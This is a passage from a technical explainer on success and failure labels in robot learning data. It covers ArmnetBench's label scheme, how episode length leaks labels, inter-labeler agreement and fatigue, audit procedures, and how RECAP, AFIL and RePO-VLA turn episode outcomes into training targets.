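Picking an arm at random would be right half the time, so the first two policies had learned nothing useful about which arm to use. Their training images didn't contain the reason for the teleoperator's choice. The increase in correct arm choices from 53 to 100 percent is far too large to be luck, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 64 points. The increase in completed placements, from 12 in 30 to 18 in 30, could well be chance.

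This experiment tests demonstrations, so extending its result to labels is an inference. Suppose a labeler at the table notices that the back of a folded shirt has bunched up, but no camera shows it. A model trained to predict the labels then gets two pictures of the same neat rectangle, one labeled success and the other failure. It can only guess based on how common each label is.

Having the labeler work from the recorded video should fix that problem, since the labels can then depend only on what the cameras recorded. Teleoperators who label their own episodes this way may still be influenced by what they remember seeing at the table. Some bunched-up shirts will also now be wrongly labeled as successes, although the model can learn these labels.

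AgiBot's third method suggests that it is better to capture the evidence in the recording. The robot could lift the finished shirt in front of a camera, or the team could add a camera at table height. Withholding the label when the view is blocked, as in the sample criterion, takes less work. But if blocked views are more common in failures, the labeled episodes will overstate the policy's success rate.

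### How ArmnetBench recorded its labels

ArmnetBench, a comparison of seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, shows how these decisions end up in a data file. Selvaraj and colleagues released about 26 hours of its recordings, consisting of 600 demonstrations and 3,118 rollouts. (The benchmark's own paper, *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), also gives the figure 3,118, but there it means the 600 demonstrations plus the 2,518 rollouts that count towards the ranking.)

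The team trained or fine-tuned each policy on 50 demonstrations per task, then ran it about 30 times on that task, or up to 60 times if the team repeated a session. One operator supervised three robot stations in the same room, two with a single arm and one with a pair. Before each rollout, the operator reset the scene and rearranged the objects by hand. There was no time limit, so the operator also decided when to give up on an attempt. *ArmnetBench v0.1* retrospectively estimates that resetting and scoring together took about 10 seconds of active work per rollout. The operator could also watch the robots in between, but still had little time to inspect details such as a hem.

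| Label | Meaning | Rollouts | Share | Reward at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful | Goal achieved cleanly | 724 | 23.2% | 1 |
| Suboptimal | Goal achieved, but with a poor-quality finish | 106 | 3.4% | 0 |
| Failure | Goal not achieved | 2,288 | 73.4% | 0 |

The middle label was rare and appeared in only four of the tasks. In one of them, folding a tea towel, the operator marked 69 of 300 rollouts successful and 39 suboptimal. The success rate for that task is 23 percent if suboptimal rollouts count as failures and 36 percent if they count as successes.

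In the released format, suboptimal episodes get no reward, so a crookedly folded towel is treated the same as one left in a heap. The files also include the three-way label, so a team can assign its own reward to suboptimal episodes, such as one half.

The files also mark the last frame of every episode as "done", whether the operator completed the task or gave up. A value function that treats both endings as final will learn that success was impossible after the last frame of a failed episode, even though the operator might have succeeded with another minute.

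### How the length of an episode gives away its label

The team cut successful and suboptimal rollouts at the moment of completion, but failures ran until the operator stopped them. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that an episode's length and any idle motion at its end therefore leak its label.

Suppose successful towel folds take 30 to 60 seconds, and the operator gives up on failed ones after about 90. A model meant to recognise a folded towel can then get nearly every label right by checking whether the video is longer than a minute. It can also check whether the robot is idle in the final seconds. Either clue is much easier to learn than what a folded towel looks like. Testing on held-out episodes won't reveal the problem, because the clue works on them too. The model fails only when it is used on episodes recorded differently. It will then label a slow but tidy fold a failure, and may label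 a crumpled towel a success if the video is short enough.

Similar leaks are common in robot data. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) examined a simulated benchmark in which successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures took 28. The step count alone separated the two perfectly.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, worked out how well a detector could do if it had no camera at all and only a clock. They measured this by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it correctly leaves alone, so that guessing scores 0.5. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successes that have ended by time τ, and F_F(τ) the share of failures. The best score from the clock alone is

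½ (1 + max over τ of [F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)])

If 90 percent of successes but only 10 percent of failures have ended by second 70, a detector that uses only elapsed time can score 0.9 by labeling every episode still running at that point a failure. Li and colleagues found that the highest score such a detector could reach was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 released sets of rollouts, some of them from real robots. On one block-pushing task, it scored 0.971, while an established failure detector scored 0.712. Li and colleagues also ran 816 new episodes with a fixed policy, and changing only the rule for ending an episode raised the time-only detector's score from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.965.

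These tests covered detectors that raise an alarm during an episode, and they did not use ArmnetBench's data. But a model that judges finished videos could use the same clue.

The remedy is to match the lengths of successful and failed videos. For each successful towel fold that lasts 45 seconds, the team picks a failed attempt at the same task and cuts it at 45 seconds. Length then no longer helps the model predict the label, and the cut usually removes the idle ending, so the prediction has to be based on the towel. Somebody should still check the shortened failures, because if a towel was neatly folded at second 45 and came undone at second 60, the video shows a good fold with a failure label.

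Cutting every episode to the length of the shortest one is simpler, but it throws away too much. On four of the tasks Li and colleagues examined, it left only 16 to 24 percent of the maximum length. That might be enough to study early warnings of failure, but most folds would not have happened by then.

Video lengths also have to be matched within each task and checked across tasks. If all towel videos last 45 seconds and all cable videos last 20, length still identifies the task, which helps predict the label because some tasks fail more often than others. When Li and colleagues cut lengths task by task in one dataset and then pooled the tasks, elapsed time alone still predicted the label slightly better than chance. In an extreme case from ArmnetBench, all 270 attempts to push a cable into its clip failed, so a model that recognises the cable in the first frame can predict failure from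 that alone.

A team recording new data can avoid most of this by letting every episode run to the same time limit, or by storing the full recording with a note of when the robot finished. Trimming can still help when training a policy. Cowling's demonstrations began with a median of 2.8 idle seconds, and one type of policy hardly ever started moving until Cowling cut them out. A team can trim a copy for behaviour cloning and keep the original for training a judge.

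## Checking labelers for disagreement and fatigue

Two people can apply the same success criterion to the same video and label it differently. To measure how often this happens, a team can have both people label the same episodes independently and calculate the share of labels that match, called *raw agreement*. This measure is easy to understand, but when most episodes are clear successes or failures, it can be high even if the labelers often disagree on the rest.

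### Why 95 percent agreement can be mediocre

Suppose two labelers watch the same 200 folding episodes. Each marks 90 percent as successes, and they agree on 95 percent of the episodes.

| | Ben: success | Ben: failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: success | 175 | 5 |
| Ana: failure | 5 | 15 |

If they had pressed the buttons at random in those proportions, without looking at the shirts, both would have pressed "success" for 81 percent of the episodes (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have pressed "failure" for 1 percent. So they would have agreed on 82 percent by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

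κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If Ben had got bored and pressed "success" every time, he would still have agreed with Ana on 90 percent of the episodes, but kappa would be 0.

Disagreements matter most among the failures. Ben agrees with 175 of Ana's 180 success labels but only 15 of her 20 failure labels. If the policy mostly succeeds, those few failure labels provide most of the information.

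Publishing the four counts is safer than publishing kappa alone, because kappa has several versions. Randolph's version calculates chance agreement as if labelers chose at random and used every label equally often. With two labels, that makes chance agreement 50 percent, so Ana and Ben would score 0.90 instead of 0.72 on the same data.

None of these numbers measures accuracy. If Ana and Ben make mistakes independently and equally often, disagreement on 5 percent of episodes means each mislabels about 2.6 percent. But if the camera hides the bunched-up back of a shirt from both, they will agree on the wrong label.

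A labeler can be perfectly consistent and still often be wrong. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with a simulator's built-in success checks on 6,500 rollouts in simulated kitchens. The built-in checks apply the same rules every time, but they matched the human labels on only 69 percent of rollouts. One check passed a mug lying on its side because the mug was near the coffee dispenser. Another passed a blender lid that touched the blender without covering the opening.

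### What robotics projects report

In that study, a second annotator relabeled 1,000 randomly chosen rollouts and matched the original human labels on 95.4 percent of them. About 58 percent of the benchmark's rollouts were successes, so if the second annotator marked successes about as often as the first, chance agreement is about 51 percent and kappa is roughly 0.91. If 90 percent of the rollouts had been successes, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.74.

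*PACER* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement separately for successes, near misses and attempts that ended in the wrong place. In its task, a robot arm moves towards a component on a computer motherboard, such as a memory stick, and a fixed routine is then meant to remove it. An attempt counts as a success if the operator judges that the routine could work reliably from where the arm has stopped. Two raters relabeled 100 cases of each kind and agreed on all 100 successes, 93 of the near misses and 98 of the attempts that ended in the wrong place.

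Perfect agreement on 100 successes is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3 percent. The near misses are more worrying because they are numerous and close to the line between success and failure. Of the 350 rollouts that the team collected for training, 79 were near misses and 55 were successes. If a second rater disagreed with 7 percent of the near-miss labels and changed all of those to success, the number of successes would rise by five or six, or about a tenth. That is the worst case, since the second rater may have chosen another kind of failure instead.

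The scored trials also stopped before the routine ran, so the raters were predicting whether it would remove the component. Their agreement figures don't measure how often it would have done so.

Labelers have more ways to disagree when they have to describe what went wrong. In *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reviewed failures using a list of 36 failure types and 15 unmet conditions, such as a lost grasp or an object left in the wrong position. Their agreement was 92.5 percent, which is good for such a long list, though the paper doesn't give the sample size or the formula behind the figure. The simulator set the success labels, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on those.

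Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eval-Actions*, asked ten experts to score the quality of real robot episodes from 1 to 10. They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between episodes rather than between raters. It was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten. The experts shared a rubric, and the researchers told them whether each attempt had succeeded. About 37 percent of the annotated episodes were failures, so part of the agreement probably comes from knowing the outcome.

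The gain from averaging should carry over to success labels. If three people each mislabel 2.6 percent of episodes independently, their majority vote is wrong on about 0.2 percent. Voting doesn't correct errors caused by a blocked view, because all three people make the same mistake.

### What makes agreement high

A simple model in which labelers always agree on clear cases and choose at random on borderline ones explains much of the variation in agreement between projects. Two labelers would then disagree on half of the borderline episodes, so they would agree on 95 percent of a set in which 10 percent of episodes are borderline. If the 39 suboptimal folds among ArmnetBench's 300 towel rollouts were the borderline cases, two labelers forced to choose between success and failure would agree on 93.5 percent of the rollouts. Borderline cases may also explain the low agreement on *RoboGrade*'s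 flagged episodes.

The share of borderline cases depends on the robot as well as the task. In the disassembly work of Liu and colleagues, 52 of the 70 rollouts for the processor were clear failures that went to the wrong region or the wrong component. For the graphics card, 68 of 70 were either successes or near misses. The same two raters could therefore look excellent on the processor and mediocre on the graphics card, even if they worked the same way on both.

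Agreement can therefore fall while a policy is getting better. Rollouts are easy to label when the robot leaves every shirt in a heap. Once it starts making crooked folds, the labelers have to decide how crooked a fold can be and still count as a success, and agreement will probably drop and stay lower until most of the folds are neat. A team that measured agreement only on early rollouts should measure it again.

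A clear rubric settles some borderline cases in advance. In the disassembly project, a doubtful attempt counts as a near miss unless the operator judges that the removal routine could work reliably. This rule raises agreement mainly because operators resolve their doubts in the same direction, not because they see the robot's position any better. It also makes false failures more likely than false successes, which is sensible for a team that will train a robot to copy the successes. The rubric includes an "uncertain" label too, but the operators gave it to none of the 350 training rollouts.

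### Long shifts and tired operators

The agreement figures above come from checks on selected episodes, and they don't show whether labels get worse during a day's work. Teleoperation can be fast and repetitive. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes AgiBot's records, which cover about 207,000 hours of collection in some 20,000 task entries, or roughly ten hours per entry. Over five to seven weeks, six operators who used a flat screen raised their output from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. The highest rate is about one item every three and a half seconds, which would leave an operator very little time to judge each item as well.

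The equipment affects how long people can work comfortably. AgiBot recorded nine sessions with each of three displays. The operator reported discomfort after an average of 62 minutes with a flat screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a virtual-reality headset. AgiBot excluded four unusually short sessions from these averages, two with the 3D screen (17 and 25 minutes) and two with the headset (3 and 8 minutes). Including them lowers the averages to 54 minutes for the 3D screen and 16 for the headset, which is still far below both screens.

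A slow connection makes the work harder too. When AgiBot added a 200-millisecond delay to a simulated task, the average time to reach a 2-centimetre target doubled from about 13 to 26 seconds.

An operator with a headache may still see clearly that a shirt is in a heap, so discomfort doesn't necessarily make labels less accurate. Studies that track the accuracy of robot success labels through a shift are hard to find, so the argument that tired operators mislabel more episodes has to rely on evidence from other kinds of labeling.

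### What other labeling work shows

The steepest decline in agreement comes from a small project by Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students labeled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. Over seven batches of about 500 tweets, their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labeling on autopilot.

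The run lengths are weaker evidence than they look. If tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels arrived in random order, perfectly attentive students would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. The late runs are only slightly longer than that, and a change in the mix of tweets could explain the difference.

Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of disagreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they sped up mostly early on, while agreement was still high. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

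The time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet predicted agreement better. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time share a context and a similar level of energy. But the gap between labels grew alongside other changes during the project, such as approaching exams. The students worked almost in step in the first two batches, but in the last one their labels for a tweet were on average more than 20 days apart. Students who labeled a tweet in the same minute may also have been in the same room, where they could have talked about it even though the tool hid their labels from one another.

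*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined changes in accuracy within single sessions, using CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat and truck. Only 18 workers, or 0.7 percent, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first hundred pictures and the second. Of those 18, one was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse, and another dropped to about 15 percent accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered completely. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures don't explain the declines.

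Half of those 18 workers passed the dataset's attention checks, which were ten easy questions spread through the session with a pass mark of 75 percent. A worker who got all five checks right in the first half but only three of five in the second would still pass with 80 percent.

Long days may matter more in skilled work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases (their *specificity*) in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. Reading a mammogram is much harder than recognising a folded shirt, so a drop that large would be surprising for most success labels.

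The largest study, however, found little sign of fatigue. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) analyzed about nine million annotations from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, expecting to find that people got worse with time. In one task, similar to success labeling, workers saw a picture with a question and an answer, and voted yes or no on whether the question was relevant and the answer right. Among the 177 people who completed at least 100 of these tasks, each with 50 votes, agreement with the majority was 88.1 percent at the start and 89.0 percent at the end. Workers who wrote image descriptions or questions and answers were nearly as stable, with average declines of about one percentage point.

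The same team then tested whether workers do only enough to get paid, by randomly assigning them to stricter or looser standards for accepting work. The standard did not affect how well people worked, but those who fell short of the strict one tended to leave. The bonuses that some robotics vendors recommend for accepted demonstrations may likewise affect who stays in the job more than how carefully they work.

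These findings conflict less than they seem to. An average over many workers can stay flat while a few workers get much worse. Workers in the Mechanical Turk study could also stop whenever they felt tired, and the study focused on those who chose to continue for at least 100 tasks. A teleoperator during a paid shift is less free to stop, and has been controlling a pair of robot arms as well as pressing buttons.

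Most robot labelers therefore probably stay steady while a few have bad hours, but this is an inference. Those bad hours would be easy to miss. If 90 percent of episodes succeed and a tired labeler presses "success" for one episode in five without looking, agreement with an attentive labeler falls by only 2 percentage points, to 98 percent, and kappa is still about 0.88. But a fifth of the failures are then labeled as successes, and a policy trained on data filtered by these labels will copy them.

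### Standards that move with the robot

Labelers' standards can also shift when they aren't tired. The scheme of Jeon and colleagues implies that standards may rise as labelers get used to better folds. They could also fall, because after an afternoon of seeing cloth left in heaps, a labeler may see a crooked fold as a success.

If a labeler's standards rise as fast as the folds improve, the success rate stays flat and the team may conclude that training has stopped working. The labels will also be inconsistent, with crooked folds from March marked as successes and better folds from May marked as failures.

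Some evidence suggests that group standards can hold steady for months. Hata and colleagues had three new workers vote on each of 15,000 image descriptions and question-answer pairs six months after the original vote, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3 percent of the time. But those workers were checking facts about pictures that hadn't changed. A single operator who watches one robot learn to fold may start to judge its attempts differently as it improves.

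A team can distinguish changes in the robot from changes in the labelers' standards by having the labelers judge the same episodes repeatedly. It could choose 50 recorded folds, many of them borderline, and mix them into the labeling queue every month. If the labelers pass 40 of the 50 in March and only 30 in May, they have become stricter, because the videos are the same. The team can then retrain the labelers on agreed examples and relabel the episodes they judged between March and May.

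When people label from video, shuffling old and new policies together in one session and hiding the dates also helps keep the comparison fair, because any shift in the labeler's standard then affects both policies alike. Someone who labels live at the table can't do this, but can keep photographs of the worst fold that passes and the best one that fails next to the robot. As a related precaution, the automatic judge of Lyu and colleagues fixes its list of conditions before it receives the final images.

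### A checking procedure

A team can combine these ideas into a routine that takes a few hours a week. The team first draws a random sample of episodes that have already been labeled, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be checked. A second person labels them from the same video without seeing the first label, preferably within a few days, and a third person settles the disagreements.

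It is best to sample successes and failures separately. Suppose a dataset has 2,700 episodes labeled as successes and 300 labeled as failures. The team rechecks 200 of each, and finds that 6 of the successes and 30 of the failures have the wrong label. Scaled up, that means:

- 3 percent of 2,700, or about 81 false successes
- 15 percent of 300, or about 45 false failures

Only about 4 percent of all labels are wrong, but the labelers marked about 24 percent of the actual failures as successes (81 of about 336, where 336 = 300 − 45 + 81). A simple random sample of 400 would have included only about 40 episodes labeled as failures, too few to estimate their error rate well. The estimate of 81 false successes is rough, since 6 errors in 200 are compatible with anything from about 40 to 170 in the full dataset. A team that cares most about false successes should recheck more of the episodes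 labeled as successes.

Hidden repeats test whether a labeler agrees with their own earlier judgment. The team adds a few videos that the person has already labeled to the queue, some near the start of a session and some near the end. For people who label live, the nearest equivalent is to have them judge the recording a week later. The repeats should include difficult cases, because the easy checks in CIFAR-10H missed half of the workers whose accuracy had dropped sharply. Repeats will not expose a mistake that the labeler makes every time, so the second labeler is still necessary.

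Run lengths cost nothing to compute, but they need a baseline. If episodes succeed independently with probability p, the average run of identical labels has length

1 / (2p(1 − p))

If outcomes are independent, the average run of identical labels is 2 episodes long at a success rate of 50 percent, about 5.6 at 90 percent and about 17 at 97 percent. Runs therefore get longer as the policy improves, even if the labeler checks every shirt. Real outcomes also cluster, as when one awkward garment fails several times in a row. The fairest comparison is between the labeler's runs and a second labeler's runs on the same episodes in the same order.

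The last check is to plot the success rate by hour and by labeler. A labeler who passes 95 percent of episodes when everyone else passes 85 percent may be lenient, or may have had a better policy or easier shirts. Rotating labelers across robots, policies and times of day makes such differences easier to interpret. If the success rate for an hour looks odd, the episodes from that hour are worth rechecking, though their labels may still be correct.

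How many episodes the team needs depends on the size of the problem it wants to detect. To compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this standard, detecting a rise in errors from 2 percent in the first hour of a shift to 5 percent in the last requires about 585 episodes from each hour. The table applies the same standard to other comparisons, except in the first row, which gives the sample size for a 95 percent confidence interval.

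| What the team wants to know | Episodes to check |
| --- | --- |
| Raw agreement, if it is near 95%, to within 2 points | About 460, labeled by two people |
| Whether errors rise from 2% to 5% between the first and last hour | About 585 from each hour |
| Whether one labeler passes 90% and another 85%, on different episodes | About 680 for each labeler |
| The same, when both label the same episodes and disagree on 7% of them | About 220 in total |
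| Whether one labeler's accuracy has collapsed from 98% to 60% | About 20 before and 20 after |

Having two people label the same episodes is much more efficient than comparing their success rates on different ones, because differences in episode difficulty don't affect the comparison. But even 460 double-labeled episodes would narrow Ana and Ben's kappa only to between about 0.61 and 0.83.

Detecting gradual fatigue takes a lot of data. An operator who labels 30 episodes an hour needs about 20 shifts to produce 585 first-hour episodes. Ten operators would need about two shifts each, or somewhat more because one person's errors tend to resemble each other. Pooling operators can also hide the rare one who stops paying attention altogether, but about 20 well-chosen check videos in each half of a session are enough to catch that person.

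The pattern of disagreements usually suggests what to fix. If disagreements cluster around one clause of the success criterion, that clause needs rewriting. If they cluster in the last hour of one person's session, shorter sessions or a later review from video will help more than a longer rubric.

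## Turning one label per episode into training targets for each action

Training has to turn one outcome label per episode into a target for every short movement the policy learns. The simplest methods treat every movement in an episode alike. More elaborate ones use a value function to estimate where the episode went well or badly.

### Keeping only the successes

Filtering needs no extra model and discards little data when most episodes succeed. But if a robot drops a shirt twice and still finishes in time, the policy learns the drops too. If the robot flattens a shirt perfectly and then botches the last fold, the policy learns nothing from the flattening.

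*ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much useful movement failed episodes contain. In simulation, the language model GPT-6 Astra took the teleoperator's role on ten tabletop tasks. It gave instructions to a smaller vision-language-action model, reviewed the movements that model proposed and corrected them where necessary. Afterwards, a language model read the log and judged whether each stretch had achieved its immediate purpose, such as grasping a red block. The program kept the successful stretches, whether or not the whole episode had succeeded, and cut them into training windows of up to 50 steps.

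Depending on the round, 47.9 to 49.7 percent of the possible starting points for these windows came from failed episodes. A filter based on the outcome label would have discarded them all. In one failed episode, the language model lined up the gripper with a digit that the robot had to move, and the smaller model made a further useful adjustment. The robot then failed to grasp the digit, but the 28 steps of lining up stayed in the training data.

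The share would be lower for a policy that rarely fails, and a language model working from a text log will have misjudged some stretches. It is also unclear how much the failed episodes helped. When Cai and colleagues put the original policy back into their finished system, success on 100 test cases fell from 52 to 29 percent, but that drop reflects the combined effect of training on successful and failed episodes.

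A team with only outcome labels can't select stretches this way, so it needs another method for finding the good parts of a failed episode.

### Giving every step the episode's label

The program can instead make every movement in a successful episode more likely and every movement in a failed one less likely. This adjusts some movements in the wrong direction, but those errors average out over enough episodes. Suppose again that eight in ten attempts succeed once the shirt lies flat, but only four in ten after a sleeve slips. If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, the movements that kept the shirt flat average +0.6 and the slip averages −0.2.

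The signal from any single episode is unreliable. One in five good movements gets −1, and two in five slips get +1. Most movements in an episode also make no difference to the result, yet the program makes all of them more likely or all of them less likely. A real robot rarely produces enough episodes to average out these errors.

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, argue that a single zero for a failed episode is too coarse, because many failures begin with a perfectly good approach. They use a number between 0 and 1 for each step. Successful episodes and recoveries get 1, and the mistakes that made a recovery necessary get 0. In a rollout that simply fails, the number fades with time:

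v(t) = V × (1 − t/T)³

Here T is the length of the episode and V measures how closely the episode resembles successful ones. The fading factor is 0.42 a quarter of the way through the episode, 0.125 at the halfway point and 0.016 at three quarters.

The fading rule suits a robot that starts well and goes wrong late. It would be misleading for a fold that collapses at second 90 because the robot pinched the wrong edge at second 20. The bad pinch would keep a factor of 0.47, while the sensible movements near the end would have factors close to zero. Liufu and colleagues report that their full method raised the average success rate after deliberately induced errors from 20 to 75 percent. Their training data also included many recoveries supplied by a planner or a person, so the fading rule can account for only part of the gain.

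### Telling the policy how the episode ended

*RePO-VLA* gives the policy each step's number as an extra input, rather than using it to set how strongly the policy copies that step. At deployment, the input is always 1. The simplest version of this conditioning uses the outcome label itself, as the word "success" or "failure". The policy can still learn how cloth and grippers behave from failed episodes, and training doesn't push it to imitate them when the input is "success".

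The word "success" or "failure" still applies to every action in the episode, so a sloppy grasp that happened to hold is labeled "success", and a careful grasp before an unrelated accident is labeled "failure".

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, replace the extra input with two separate parts of the model. Their method, AFIL, uses one shared vision-language model to interpret the scene, then one action generator trained on successes and another trained on failures. Like many current robot policies, these generators begin with random numbers and turn them into a movement by removing noise in several steps. At each step, AFIL combines the two noise predictions, n_s from the success generator and n_f from the failure generator:

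n = n_s − λ × n_f, where λ = α × (1 − cos(n_s, n_f))

When the two predictions point the same way, their cosine is 1, so λ is zero and the failure generator has no effect. This matters early in an episode, when the robot reaches for the object in much the same way whether or not it will later succeed. When the predictions are at right angles, λ equals α, a strength the team chooses, and the failure generator steers the movement away from what the robot did next in failed attempts.

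In the real-robot test, an arm had to pick up a yellow cube from five starting positions, ten times each. The trained model succeeded in 50 percent of trials with the failure generator switched off and 92 percent with it switched on. At one position, the number of successes rose from zero to eight. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to luck, though picking up a cube is a much shorter task than folding a shirt.

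The gain was smaller on a longer simulated task, placing a bowl on a plate and a spoon on the bowl. When Zheng and colleagues used raw failures without corrected attempts, success rose from 38.6 to 50.7 percent. Too much steering also lowers success, which fell from 84.7 percent at α = 1 to 76.0 percent at α = 5 on a simulated cube-stacking task.

AFIL never works out which movement caused a failure. It relies on successes and failures looking different at the moments that matter.

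### How RECAP predicts the outcome from each moment

RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, does try to find those moments. It first turns the outcome label into a reward for each step:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step of a successful episode
- −C_fail, a large penalty, for the last step of a failed one

The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then to the end of the episode. In a successful episode, it is minus the number of steps left. The penalty for failure has to be large, because otherwise a robot that failed after 20 seconds would get a better return than one that succeeded after 100.

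RECAP favors fast folds because its designers added a reward of −1 per step, not because the labeler judged speed. The designers then divided the returns by the task's maximum episode length to scale them to between −1 and 0.

Next, RECAP trains a value function, a vision-language model with a 670-million-parameter backbone. RECAP sorts the returns into 201 bins, and the model learns to predict the probability of each bin from the robot's observation and the instruction. The predicted value is the average over the bins, weighted by those probabilities.

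Each training target is as crude as in the previous methods, because every moment of a failed episode gets a poor return, including those when the robot was doing well. But the value function averages over many episodes, so it can still predict a good return for a scene that usually leads to success.

The advantage of a movement compares the prediction before it with what happened afterwards:

advantage = rewards over the next stretch + value after the stretch − value now

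Suppose −1 stands for the full 200 seconds allowed for a T-shirt. A predicted value of −0.40 then means the robot is about 80 seconds from finishing, and the total reward over the next 10 seconds is −0.05.

| | The fold goes well | The robot drops the shirt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value now | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Rewards over the next 10 seconds | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Value after those 10 seconds | −0.30 | −0.55 |
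| Advantage | −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.05 | −0.05 − 0.55 + 0.40 = −0.20 |

In the first case, the robot did 20 seconds' worth of work in 10, so it gained 10 seconds. In the second, it is now 110 seconds from finishing and has lost 40. (The 10-second stretch is only for illustration. When Physical Intelligence fine-tunes a policy for one task, the stretch is 50 steps, or one second.)

RECAP then reduces the advantage to one bit again. During training, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" with that movement if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. At deployment, the text is always "Advantage: positive", so the robot no longer needs the value function.

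Physical Intelligence usually sets the threshold so that about 40 percent of the data from each round of rollouts counts as positive. For the T-shirts and shorts task, only about 10 percent does, because the policy already succeeded but worked slowly. "Positive" therefore means roughly "among the better things this robot has done on this task", and that standard can change from round to round.

The text changes how often the robot chooses each movement. Suppose the robot tugged a wrinkled shirt 60 percent of the time and flicked it 40 percent of the time, and the advantage was positive for 20 percent of the tugs and 70 percent of the flicks. Positive tugs then make up 12 percent of all the movements and positive flicks 28 percent, so flicks account for 70 percent of the positive movements. A policy that has learned these proportions will choose the flick 70 percent of the time when the text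 is "Advantage: positive", up from 40 percent.

The team can sharpen this preference further with an exponent β:

new chance ∝ old chance × (chance given "positive" / old chance)^β

The chance of a flick is 70 percent with β = 1, as above, and about 89 percent with β = 2. To allow β to be adjusted, RECAP omits the text from 30 percent of the training examples, so the policy also learns how often each movement occurs overall. Physical Intelligence uses β = 1 by default and warns that high values can make the robot's motions too aggressive.

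After each round of practice, the team retrains both models on all the data collected so far for that task, starting from the original pre-trained models each time to prevent gradual drift. A round of training took an average of about 200 hours on one H100 GPU.

### RECAP on laundry, espresso and boxes

Physical Intelligence compared the final policies with policies that had the same pre-training and then learned each task from demonstrations alone. *Throughput* is the number of successes per hour, so it rises when the robot fails less often or works faster.

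| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 rollouts | Throughput up by about 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 rollouts and 287 correction episodes | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved; success still below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 rollouts and 429 correction episodes | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
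| Box assembly | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 rollouts and 360 correction episodes | Throughput fell after the first round, then rose sharply; about 90% success at folding and at labelling the box |

One robot also made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

These gains can't all be attributed to the outcome labels, because three of the four tasks also used corrections. The clearest case is the T-shirt task, where the robot practised without any. On that task, the labels and the time each attempt took were enough to make a competent policy considerably faster.

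Results on the same task depended heavily on the training target. Physical Intelligence tested two established methods with the same data and value function. *Advantage-weighted regression* copies each movement with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage, which makes it a soft version of filtering. It reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower. *Proximal policy optimization* adjusts the probability of each movement directly while limiting how far the policy can move from the old one. It needed a very tight limit to stay stable on recorded data, and with that limit it didn't perform well.

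The collar-up experiment tested whether the labels could remove one specific fault. A single orange T-shirt started flat on the table, in a position where the demonstration-trained policy often folded it incorrectly. The labelers marked an episode as a success only if the robot folded the shirt within 200 seconds, with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 episodes each, the policy succeeded 97 percent of the time.

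As in the earlier collar example, the labels could convey this requirement only because the team already knew about it. The team had written the collar into the criterion and chosen a starting position that would provoke the mistake.

It is also uncertain whether the labels did this alone. The main text of the preprint states that the policy learned without any intervention data, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The later conference version repeats that the robot learned entirely from autonomous data. If training included the corrections, teleoperators may have shown the robot how to turn the collar up.

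In either case, the robot must sometimes get the fold right, or there is no success for the label to reinforce. Physical Intelligence describes RECAP's exploration as fairly naive because it relies on random variation in the policy and on human interventions to discover new solutions.

### Sharing out the credit when a person takes over

RECAP marks every correction "Advantage: positive" without using the value function. If a teleoperator spends five seconds fumbling with a sleeve before freeing it, the policy learns to treat the fumbling as good. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that people can't guarantee the best possible behaviour, but uses the rule because corrections are a good way to fix large mistakes.

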